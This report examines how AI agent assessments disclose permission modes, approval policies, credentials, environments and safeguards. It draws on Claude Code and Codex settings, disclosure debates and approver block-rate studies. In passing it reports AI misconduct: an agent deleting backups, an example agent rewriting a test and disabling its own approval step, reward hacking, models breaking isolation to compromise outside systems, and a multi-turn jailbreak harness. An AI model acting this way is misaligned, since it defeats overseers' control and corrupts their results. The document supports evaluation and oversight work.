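# How published AI agent assessments report permissions, approvals, credentials and test environments

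## What a permission and approval configuration consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Developers, independent evaluators and academic groups test what agents can do and how often they cause damage, and publish success rates, counts of harmful actions and accounts of individual incidents. Those results depend on the model and on the test settings: which actions the testers allowed, who approved the others, which accounts the agent could use and where it ran.

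For example, a tester might instruct an agent to free disk space on a full build server so that the test suite can run again. The model finds a folder of old database backups and issues a command to delete it. On the first night, the tester has set the software to require approval for every command that changes files, and has started the run from a script. Nobody is there to approve the command, so the software refuses it, and the model reports that it could not free the space. On the second night, the tester switches approvals off and gives the agent an administrator's account. The same command deletes the backups without waiting for approval, and the test suite passes.

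The tester would log a failed task without damage for the first night and a completed task with serious damage for the second, even though the model issued the same command both times. A reader who has only the model's name and the two outcomes cannot tell that the commands were the same, and might attribute the difference to chance or a model update.

### The five parts

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a control loop, which returns each tool result to the model so that it can choose the next step. The model only produces text, some of which requests tool calls. The harness carries out or blocks each request, so many permission and approval settings are part of the harness.

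The permission mode is the product setting that decides which kinds of action run immediately, which need approval and which the harness refuses. For actions that need approval, the approval policy specifies whether a person, a script or another model decides, and on what basis. On the first night, the permission mode required approval for the deletion, and the approval policy relied on a person who was asleep.

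Credentials are the accounts, keys and tokens the agent can use, along with the access each one gives. The execution environment is the machine or container where the agent's actions take effect, including its isolation from other systems, its network access, and how the testers reset it between runs. Safeguards are filters, classifiers and monitors around the model that can block or flag its actions. They are separate from the approval policy. Together, all five parts make up a test's configuration.

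Approval policies and safeguards are easy to confuse because a classifier can serve as either one. An approver decides whether to allow actions that the permission mode sends to it, while a safeguard monitors traffic regardless of the mode. Claude Code, a coding agent, has both. In one of its modes, a classifier approves or blocks commands. A separate probe on the developer's servers scans incoming tool results for suspicious content before they reach the model.

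### The permission modes of Claude Code

Anthropic documents six permission modes for Claude Code, which users run in a terminal, in a code editor or from a script. The modes differ most when no user is watching.

In Manual mode, which appears as `default` in configuration files, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. At a terminal, it waits for the user to answer the prompt. When run from a script, it denies the action unless the user has arranged an answer beforehand through an allow rule that matches the action, a hook (a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call), or a function or tool that answers permission requests for the user.

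The `acceptEdits` mode lets the model create and edit files in the working directory without a prompt, and run a few filesystem commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files. Other shell commands outside the read-only set still need approval. Anthropic does not say explicitly what happens to those commands in an unattended `acceptEdits` run. They are probably denied, as in Manual mode, but a tester would have to try it to confirm.

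Plan mode restricts the model to research and a written plan, and blocks edits until someone approves the plan. A run with nobody present therefore ends with a proposed plan. Claude Code does not enforce these blocks in terminal sessions where the user has made the most permissive mode available, so an edit the model attempts while planning goes through. It does enforce them in runs from a script.

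In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the person. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier's long default list of blocked actions includes production deploys, force pushes to a code repository, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which would cover the backups on the build server. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. An unattended run usually can't prompt a user, so the blocked action does not run and the model continues with the task.

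In auto mode, the wording of the task is also part of the approval policy because the classifier reads the user's messages. An instruction such as "don't push" makes it block pushes that the default rules allow. Specific permission can also clear a block, so naming the exact folder to delete can allow a deletion that "free some space" would not. A tester who reports "auto mode" without the task prompt omits part of what determined the approvals.

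The `dontAsk` mode is for unattended work. In this mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, and runs only what needs no approval in Manual mode or what the user has approved in advance. It behaves much like Manual mode in a script, but is more useful to a tester because the denial does not depend on how the session started.

The last mode, `bypassPermissions`, switches off prompts and safety checks, so tool calls execute immediately. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and deleting certain critical directories, such as the filesystem root or the user's home directory, still brings up a prompt in the terminal. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code denies the deletion. From v2.1.311, users can turn off this prompt too. Anthropic tells users to reserve the mode for isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet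 access, so readers learn little about a test's risk from the mode alone unless they also know the environment.

### What a product's name leaves open

Claude Code takes its starting mode from a command-line flag, then from a settings file, and only then from a built-in default that depends on the version and on how the run starts. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor default to auto mode from v2.1.283. Runs from a script, or through the software kit for building on Claude Code, default to Manual mode from v2.1.302, and Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless one of the advance arrangements covers them. Before v2.1.302, such runs could start in auto mode if they did not fetch feature flags from Anthropic, for example because the user had turned telemetry off.

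Three testers could each truthfully report running Claude Code with default settings. The first worked at a terminal, where a classifier approved actions. The second used a script on v2.1.302, and Claude Code refused every action that needed approval. The third used a script on an earlier version with telemetry off and may have had the classifier. If the task required installing a project's listed dependencies, the classifier would allow it by default, but an unattended run in Manual mode would deny it. The second tester would then measure a weaker agent because of the permission mode, not the model.

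The choice of model can also change the permission mode. Auto mode does not support older models such as Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. If a terminal session requests auto mode with an unsupported model, Claude Code starts the session in Manual mode. A tester who uses the same auto-mode command to compare Opus 4.5 with a newer model is therefore comparing two different configurations.

### The approval and sandbox settings of Codex

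Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, divides the same decisions differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. The sandbox mode sets what a command can technically do: `read-only`, `workspace-write` (edits within the project folder and temporary directories) or `danger-full-access` (no sandbox). The `approval_policy` setting determines when Codex must stop and request approval. A third setting, `approvals_reviewer`, sets who answers those requests.

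OpenAI uses the term "approval policy" differently from this report. Its `approval_policy` setting determines when a request arises and, together with the sandbox mode, serves as the permission mode defined above. The `approvals_reviewer` setting determines who decides the request, which this report calls the approval policy. An evaluator who writes only that "the approval policy was on-request" has therefore described part of the permission mode, but not whether a person or a model decided the requests.

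The settings also change quickly. The developer Crosley tested version 0.149.1 and found that Codex fails to start with `untrusted`, a value that used to make it prompt before any command outside a known-safe list (*Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, 2026). OpenAI had removed the value on 20 August 2026, leaving three others, but its documentation still showed it five days later. By 18 November, Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 0.170.0, so a report that names Codex settings without a version number may describe settings that no longer exist.

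The table lists the remaining values and what happens when an action needs approval and nobody is present. Crosley found that the interactive program stalls. The other outcomes follow from OpenAI's documentation.

| Codex setting | What runs without approval | Action that needs approval, nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| `on-request`, reviewer `user` | Actions the sandbox permits | The interactive program stalls at the first request |
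| `on-request`, reviewer `auto_review` | Actions the sandbox permits | A reviewer agent decides; if the review fails or times out, the action does not run |
| `granular` | Actions the sandbox permits | Codex rejects requests in the categories the user has switched off; the others go to the reviewer |
| `never`, with a sandbox | Actions the sandbox permits | Codex makes no request, and the sandbox stops the action |
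| `never`, with `danger-full-access` | Everything | The case does not arise |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer agent as a Codex agent with the narrower job of deciding whether one boundary-crossing action should run. Companies and individual users can rewrite the reviewer's policy, so the name "auto-review" identifies the mechanism but not its rules. When Codex operates desktop applications, OpenAI still sends the approval request for each application to the user rather than to the reviewer. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, *权限*, states that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox.

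Codex has a separate command for unattended runs, `codex exec`. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* gives the default sandbox as read-only, so by default the agent on the build server could not delete anything. The page does not give the default for approvals. An older copy, onlinetool.cc's *Non-interactive mode*, states that Codex requests no approvals in this mode. That fits the rest of the design, but a year-old mirror is weak evidence. Anthropic documents its default for unattended runs much more definitively.

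As with Claude Code, reporting that Codex ran with "default settings" does not identify its configuration. When a user launches the interactive program in a folder under version control, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`; in any other folder it recommends `read-only`. If a benchmark copies its task files into a folder without version control, the agent could therefore start out unable to edit them. OpenAI has also introduced permission profiles, named sets of file and network rules, which do not combine with the older sandbox settings. A tester can select a profile but still run Codex under the older settings, because according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, those settings take precedence if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, unless an administrator enforces profiles.

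The local and cloud versions of Codex differ most in how they handle credentials. In the cloud, Codex removes the secrets that a user has configured before the agent starts work. According to the comments in OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*, commands on a local machine inherit all of the user's environment variables by default, and the filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN is off unless the user turns it on. Many developers keep access keys in such variables. If a tester writes nothing about credentials, the agent may have had none, or it may have had whatever credentials were in the tester's shell.

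Similarly, an agent described as running "without network access" could still read web results throughout the test. Commands in the default sandbox cannot reach the internet, but the agent's web search still works, using an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. Under full access, the search switches to live results.

Codex can record most of this, though its logging is off by default. When turned on, it records the sandbox mode and approval setting at the start of each conversation. For each tool call, it records whether the call was approved or denied and whether that decision came from the configuration or the user. A run record is a saved log of the agent's actions, the tool results, the approval decisions and the settings in force.

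### Three kinds of publication and one reading rule

Readers learn about agent tests mainly from system cards, third-party evaluation reports and benchmark papers. A system card is a developer's report on the capabilities and safety tests of a model or product at release. The developer built the harness and the safeguards, so it knows every setting. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit research organisation METR or a government institute, test models or products made by others. They often depend on the developer for access and may not know which safeguards the developer had active. Benchmark papers, mostly from academic groups, present a fixed set of tasks and several models' scores on them, usually obtained in the group's own harness.

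Assessments also differ in purpose, which affects the configuration to expect. A tester measuring the most a model can do will set up the test to draw out its strongest performance, which is called elicitation, and will tend to remove approvals and safeguards that get in the way. A tester studying how a product behaves in customers' hands needs to keep them, because they are part of what the tester has to measure. Either choice is legitimate, provided the reader can see which one the tester made.

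One rule serves for all three kinds of publication, applied to each of the five parts. An item is "stated" if a reader could set it up again from what the publication gives, "partly stated" if the publication names it without its value, and "not stated" otherwise. These invented examples show where the line falls:

| Part | Partly stated | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | "Claude Code with permission prompts enabled" | Claude Code v2.1.302, run from a script in `dontAsk` mode, with the allow rules listed |
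| Approval policy | "An automated reviewer approved actions" | The reviewing model, its instructions, and what happens when it gives no answer |
| Credentials | "The agent had a test account" | One token with write access to one throwaway repository, and no other keys in the environment |
| Execution environment | "A sandboxed container" | A named container image, outbound traffic blocked except to one package mirror, rebuilt before each run |
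| Safeguards | "Production safeguards were active" | Each filter or monitor by name, and whether it blocked actions or only flagged them |

A setting counts as stated if the publication explicitly reports an absence, such as "the agent had no credentials". A default also counts if the publication gives the version and how the run was started, because a reader can then reproduce it. For example, "Claude Code v2.1.302, run from a script with no mode, allow rules or hooks set" is enough to count the permission mode as stated, but "Claude Code" alone is not. When a system card covers dozens of tests, a setting counts only for the tests the developer links it to.

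Under this rule, assessments earn marks for what they disclose, not for the quality of the test. A tester who gave an agent live administrator keys on an open network and reported all of that would get full marks for credentials and environment, while a careful laboratory that wrote only "in a secure sandbox" would not.

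## Three views on how much an assessment should disclose

Some researchers want publications to state a test's full configuration beside every agent result. OpenAI wants evaluators to decide what claim a test supports and then report whatever is needed to support that claim. Canada's AI safety institute favours openness by default, but wants evaluators to withhold certain details from the public. These positions differ less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement is about material other than permissions, approvals and credentials.

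### Full disclosure

The case for full disclosure rests on what a test measures. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of work available by 31 August 2026, define the unit of analysis as a configured system:

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*)

*M* is the model and *H* the harness, including its handling of identity and credentials. *E* is the environment where actions take effect. *U* is the user or institution that gives the agent its objective and authority, and may stay available to approve actions or take over. A score describes the whole system, *S*, so listing only model names in a table attributes the system's results to the model alone.

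Zhu and Cai also point out that people call a system "more agentic" whether it has gained a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task, or access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others. A weak model can hold broad credentials, for example. To tell whether a new model is riskier than the last one, readers have to know that only the model changed.

They propose that every agent evaluation report six objects:

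1. The exact model endpoint or weights, with the decoding settings and reasoning budget.
2. The harness: its prompts, context policy, memory, tools, retries, subagents and verifiers.
3. The environment's reset conditions, network access and credentials, and whether the test touched other people or live resources.
4. Separate counts of the outcomes that the agent attempted, technically completed, completed within policy, and completed with outside verification.
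5. Repeated trials, costs, latency, the frequency of interventions and the severity of failures, as well as the best result.
6. Archived action traces and artefacts, within the limits of privacy and security.

The item on the environment would have partly explained the two nights on the build server, because the tester would have had to mention the administrator's account. Separate outcome counts would also help. The second night's run completed the task, but it would not count as completed within policy if the owner's rules protected backups.

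However, the list includes neither the permission mode nor the approval policy. A team that followed it exactly would publish how often people intervened, but not which actions needed approval or who decided. Elsewhere in the review, Zhu and Cai do count approval gates as part of an operational harness, and they want any security claim to come with the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary. They also explain why "a human approved the agent's actions" is a weak description. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later command, and someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A reader would need to know what the approver saw. The standard is a proposal, and Zhu and Cai have not tried it out on published reports.

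*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) comes closer to a usable form by dividing the harness into eight components. Permissions and sandboxing each get a mandatory field because either can fail while the other works. An agent can destroy files in its own workspace without authorisation even if the sandbox is intact, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has escaped the sandbox. If a report mentions only a "security layer", readers cannot tell which of these failures was possible.

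Under permissions, evaluators would record the active mode, the rules in force, their order of precedence, and what enforces them. Under sandboxing, they would record the mechanism, its version and what it restricts. Gertler and colleagues also want the configuration at the start and end of each run, and any material change during it, because some agents can edit their own settings. In their example, an agent rewrites a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. A description written at release would still fit the product but would misdescribe that run. Their form has no separate field for credentials, which Zhu and Cai mention explicitly.

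Full disclosure is less demanding than it sounds. Gertler and colleagues warn that unlimited detail would reproduce every product's full settings tree and prevent comparison, so they want a small mandatory core with optional extensions. They accept that vendors may regard harness design as proprietary, and they would not require public records to include source code or private prompts. They drew their eight components from coding agents and call the extension to other kinds of agent a hypothesis.

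Government testers at Singapore's AI Safety Institute have met the same problem in practice. Their *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says that results from tests of whole systems depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments. It calls for shared reporting standards that allow comparison without leaving out that context.

### Claim-based reporting

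OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) starts from the claim instead. Evaluators first say what the test was meant to establish, and then report the evidence that a reader needs to judge it. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Setup OpenAI recommends | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can complete tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools, elicitation guidance, effort allowed, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a credible proxy |
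| Comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | Tasks, tools, scoring method, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the assumed adversary | Safeguard configuration, the behaviour tested, the attack strategy and its harness, and the effort allowed |

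Whether an omission matters depends on the claim. An assessment can underestimate a model's capability if the harness holds the model back. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which require long, multi-step tool use, when the harness used compaction. Compaction preserves the context a task needs as a run gets longer, and an evaluator who used a harness without it would have underestimated the model. A small token budget can have the same effect. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to present such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling on the model's capability.

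A plain harness is acceptable for comparing models as long as it stays the same. OpenAI gives METR's time horizon as a good example. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given reliability, and it uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When METR changed its evaluation software, it disclosed the change and retested models. A safeguard test needs a realistic attacker. UK AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that repeated a jailbreak (an attack pattern that gets past safeguards) across every turn of a session. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could not have claimed that the safeguards resist stronger attacks.

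This approach has an advantage over a fixed form because evaluators have to explain why a setting matters. It also addresses problems that no record of settings would reveal. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scorer. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

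OpenAI wants reports on agents to describe the tested system by its model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards. The list omits approval policy and credentials. A careful evaluator could report approvals under harness or safeguards, since OpenAI's glossary includes control logic in the harness and "other protections" in safeguards. The glossary also defines configuration broadly, as the exact tested system and the conditions of the evaluation. But an evaluator could cover every item on the list without saying who approved the agent's actions or whose accounts it used.

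That could easily happen under OpenAI's own advice. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline for its models in Codex, and suggests the Codex command-line program as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. The default sandbox for unattended Codex runs is read-only, so evaluators whose tasks involve editing files have to change it. OpenAI doesn't specifically ask them in the playbook to report the new value.

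In a later post about cyber evaluations by outside testers, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access and how it sets expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. The review covers how testers run evaluations, not what they publish, but a tester who has agreed on credential handling in advance could easily report it.

### Capability ceilings and propensity findings

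In the playbook's first footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test propensity (what a model tends to do) and says more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for agents, contrasts propensity with capability (what a model can do). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties propensity to deployment conditions, so a measurement under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

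Approval settings may matter very little when a test measures a model's capability ceiling. To find the most a model can do on the build server, for example, a tester needs every useful action to go through. The agent has the same freedom whether the software skips approvals or a script answers yes to each request. An approver who refuses or stalls will usually lower the score, although one who explains a refusal could raise it by giving the agent a hint. For most capability tests, one sentence stating that no approval step blocked an action would be enough.

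Even for a capability test, a report should describe credentials and network access in more detail. An agent with internet access might look up the answer, and an agent with an administrator's account can take steps that an ordinary account would not allow.

Approvals affect what the tester counts for a propensity finding. The two nights on the build server are equally bad if the tester counts attempted deletions, but only the second is bad if the tester counts lost backups. Approvals also change how a run continues. When an approver blocks the first harmful step, nobody finds out what the model would have done next. But the model may look for a way around the block, which a tester would never see with approvals off. A model that expects someone to check its actions might also behave better than one that does not.

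The evidence for that last effect is weaker than one might expect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered study from UK AISI, varied 12 features of a scenario across 23 models and 11 environments, such as an email assistant and a spam filter. It used 628,653 samples to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, broadly meaning actions on the model's own initiative that people would disapprove of. Implying that humans would review the model's actions seldom had a large effect, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. Instructions to act independently or to consult humans had some of the largest effects.

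Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the scenario hinted at review, not whether an approver could stop an action, so their results cannot show how blocking changes what testers count or how runs continue. They had also adjusted the environments until the behaviour appeared, because the first versions typically produced none, and some models visibly recognised that they were in a test. Still, a tester who reports the approval policy but not the system prompt may be omitting the more influential of the two.

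OpenAI reported a much larger effect, though for a combination of settings. In July 2026, its models broke through isolation controls during internal cyber evaluations and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then developed a new evaluation. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the measured propensity to compromise systems outside the task's scope can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one evaluation. Because the harness and prompt changed together, the effect of approvals, if any, cannot be isolated.

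If OpenAI applied its own principle to propensity claims, it would have to ask for much more than its current list includes. These claims describe how an agent behaves under certain conditions, so readers need to know what the conditions were, including who could stop the agent and which accounts it held. For propensity claims, claim-based reporting would therefore require nearly the same information as full disclosure.

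A harder problem for claim-based reporting is that people later use results for claims they weren't meant to support. OpenAI's July evaluations tested cyber skills without the safeguards of its released products, and people now discuss the results as evidence of how the models behave. Zhu and Cai cite a similar case from Anthropic. Testers ran pre-release models without cyber safeguards, and the models took unauthorised actions on the live internet because a third party's environment was misconfigured or deliberately connected. An evaluator who planned to report only on capability might not have thought to mention network access until the incident. Evaluators therefore have good reason to record the full configuration every time, even if they publish only part of it.

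### Selective disclosure

The case for withholding information starts from the harm a report itself could do. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute post hosted by the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default. Its minimum for any report includes the model or system tested and its settings. But it distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, but not information that would help attackers. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

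ISED gives two main reasons to hold material back: misuse and contamination. A full account of a successful jailbreak would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model, and a dataset for testing knowledge of weapons has to contain that knowledge. If evaluators publish their test questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the test no longer measures anything useful. ISED advises evaluators to keep a share of each test set private. For hazardous datasets, it advises them to describe how they built and checked the data, perhaps with synthetic examples.

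Other papers describe similar arrangements. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing broad insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of public disclosure for a review of a developer: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. A bare statement gives outsiders no information about the findings, but it may make developers more willing to take part. That is a serious argument for it, because no one learns anything from a review that a developer refuses to allow.

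Misuse and contamination are reasons to withhold only a small part of a test's configuration. They do not apply to the permission mode, because developers document their modes publicly and an attacker gains nothing from learning that a test ran in `bypassPermissions`.

An evaluator can safely disclose whether a person, a script or a model decided which requests to approve. The exact instructions of a reviewing model are more sensitive, because someone who knows them could word a request so that it passes. The risk depends on the product, though, as Anthropic already publishes the default rules of its classifier.

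Nobody proposes publishing the credentials themselves, but an assessment can disclose the kind of account and the access it gives. A description such as "one token with write access to one throwaway repository" is of no use to an attacker. An evaluator might have grounds to leave out the name of an outside company whose live systems the agent could reach, but could still state that the systems were live.

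Publishing the execution environment's container image could contaminate the test, because the image may include the task files and even the hidden answers. Evaluators can still describe the network rules, isolation and reset procedure separately, since these do not reveal the tasks.

The misuse argument is strongest for safeguards. A list of active filters, with their thresholds and the attack that got past them, comes close to the guide that ISED warns about. Disclosing only whether the safeguards were on or off is much less sensitive. Similarly, the examples of hazardous information in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, all concern weapons and pathogens, not test settings.

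So the two reasons can justify withholding the contents of some parts, such as a reviewer's instructions, a container's files and a filter's thresholds. They rarely justify withholding who approved what, with which access, and where. Commercial secrecy could justify withholding more, though ISED does not list it as a reason. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses what developers could tell outside evaluators in confidence, and places permissions, tools and scaffolds at the minimal level of disclosure. Its concern about revealing intellectual property and details useful to attackers applies to comprehensive disclosure.

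If an evaluator withholds a reviewing model's instructions, even for good reason, other testers cannot set up the same approval policy, and the assessment reports that item only partly. Giving the instructions to a trusted body would let that body compare the results, but the public would have to trust its conclusions. In practice, keeping summaries short may reduce configuration reporting more than any security concern does, because settings are easy to cut.

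Governments have not yet settled how much an assessment of an agent should disclose. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, is the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers automated tests of language models, which the members expect to be among the first that new evaluators run. It excludes agentic evaluations, propensity evaluations and adversarial tests of safeguards. The network says many of the practices also apply to agents, but for matters such as sandbox configuration it refers readers elsewhere, including to draft guidance from the US standards body NIST. It asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were enabled and to justify the choice.

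The members had already listed their disagreements in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They did not settle what evaluators should withhold or how flexible a report template should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, particularly on agentic capabilities.

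### Where the views part

None of the published lists includes all five parts of a configuration by name. The table compares the six objects, the mandatory fields for a harness, and the details OpenAI wants in reports on agents.

| Part | Zhu and Cai | Gertler and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Not named | Active mode, rules and precedence | Not named |
| Approval policy | Only the frequency of interventions | Partly, under permissions | Not named |
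| Credentials | Named | No separate field | Not named |
| Execution environment | Reset, network access and live resources | Sandbox mechanism, version and scope | Not named |
| Safeguards | Not named | Partly, under checks on outputs | Named |

Most of the missing items would fit under a broad heading such as "harness", so "not named" does not mean that the authors consider an item unimportant. But evaluators fill in the headings they see, so two teams could follow the same list and publish different facts.

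The most basic disagreement is a factual one about whether permission and approval settings change results. Supporters of full disclosure assume that these settings can affect any result, while supporters of claim-based reporting allow that some results may barely depend on them. If experiments showed that changing the approver affected neither task completion nor harmful attempts, the case for making approvers a mandatory field would be much weaker. If the effect were large, it would be hard to defend a reporting list without that field.

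People also disagree about whether current reports suffice. OpenAI bases its playbook partly on published work in which METR and UK AISI described their harnesses, budgets and changes of method. Gertler and colleagues think reports still give product names and benchmark scores without disclosing the harnesses behind them. Both could be right if evaluators describe tools and budgets well but approvals and accounts badly.

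Readers also may not be able to trust the settings that a report states. A tester may misread a default, and Gertler and colleagues warn that an agent able to switch off an approval could also leave the change out of the record. Publishing run records would let outsiders check the settings, but concerns about privacy, security and contamination are most justified for full logs.

Finally, people who agree on everything else still have to decide how little disclosure is enough. Zhu and Cai ask for six objects, and Gertler and colleagues ask for fifteen mandatory fields, three of them for every run. A small team with dozens of tests will not fill in fifteen fields for each, and a long form that nobody completes is less useful than a short one. At a minimum, a reader comparing two studies should be able to tell whether a difference in results came from the models or from what the testers allowed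 them to do.

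## How much permission and approval settings change results

The case for requiring approval settings in every report depends on how far those settings move the results. A simple formula shows where they can act:

harmful outcomes per trial = attempt rate × share that pass approval × share that take effect

The attempt rate is the number of harmful actions the agent tries per trial. Some share of those attempts passes the approval step, or all of them if there is no such step. The credentials and the execution environment then let some share of the passed attempts take effect. On the build server, the agent tried to delete the backups on both nights, so the attempt rate was 1 each time. Nobody approved the deletion on the first night, so the share that passed was 0. On the second night both shares were 1, and the agent destroyed the backups.

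Because the terms multiply, a setting can decide the result of one test and be irrelevant in another. If a model almost never attempts anything harmful, no approver can change the count much. If the agent's account cannot delete files, the damage does not depend on who approves a deletion. A safeguard that blocks actions would multiply the product by one more share.

The formula treats the attempt rate as fixed, although an agent may give up after a refusal or try again. Järviniemi and colleagues found that hinting at human review had a weak effect, which gives this assumption some support, but they did not test refusals. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one attempt. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a small test of coding agents, Dhuri (2026) counted five attempts to cross a forbidden boundary, made up of 11 separate requests. Counting each request as an attempt would have more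 than doubled the attempt rate.

### People and a classifier as approvers

The largest measurement of the approval step is in Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

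The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

People also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. A report that states only that "a person approved each action" could therefore describe approvers whose blocking rates differ threefold.

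To see how these rates would change a published result, suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials and the agent makes one harmful attempt in each of 40. The credentials and environment would let all 40 attempts take effect.

| Approval step | Share of attempts that pass | Harmful outcomes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 |
| A person | 86.4% | About 35 |
| The classifier | 11.0% | About 4 |

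The model makes the same attempts in every row. A reader who saw 40 harmful outcomes in one report and 4 in another, with no mention of approvals, might conclude that the second model was ten times safer. Human approval makes much less difference here. Chance could easily produce a difference of five harmful outcomes between two runs of 100 trials under identical settings.

Restricted credentials can produce the same low count. If there is no approval step but the agent's account lets only one attempt in ten take effect, the count is also 4. The harm could rise tenfold if a customer later gave that agent an account with broader permissions. When an evaluator reports only the total, readers can't tell which setting kept it low.

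Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. The study tested a single, obvious kind of danger, with one command per session. An approver that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused.

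Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This is consistent with users approving prompts without checking them, but it cannot show how many dangerous commands they miss, because most prompts concern safe ones. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to scrutinise some requests.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. A test in Manual mode on such a user's machine could differ considerably from one on a fresh installation.

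Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The pipeline may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

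### How far the human rate transfers

People supervising an agent catch far more of its overreach under some permission settings than others. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 113 people who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions, such as booking a ride or replying to an invitation. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

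Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. At that rate, the 40 attempts in the example would lead to about 16 harmful outcomes instead of 35. The sessions were short and the prompts described each action in plain language, so participants had less reason to approve actions without reading them than someone reviewing a fiftieth shell command.

The block rate depended heavily on the action. In the group that had to approve every action, 4 of 34 people stopped the assistant from phoning the airport, and 27 of 34 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling.

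Yan also varied the approval design while keeping the actions identical. In one group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants blocked 53.9% of them. In another group, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. That group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

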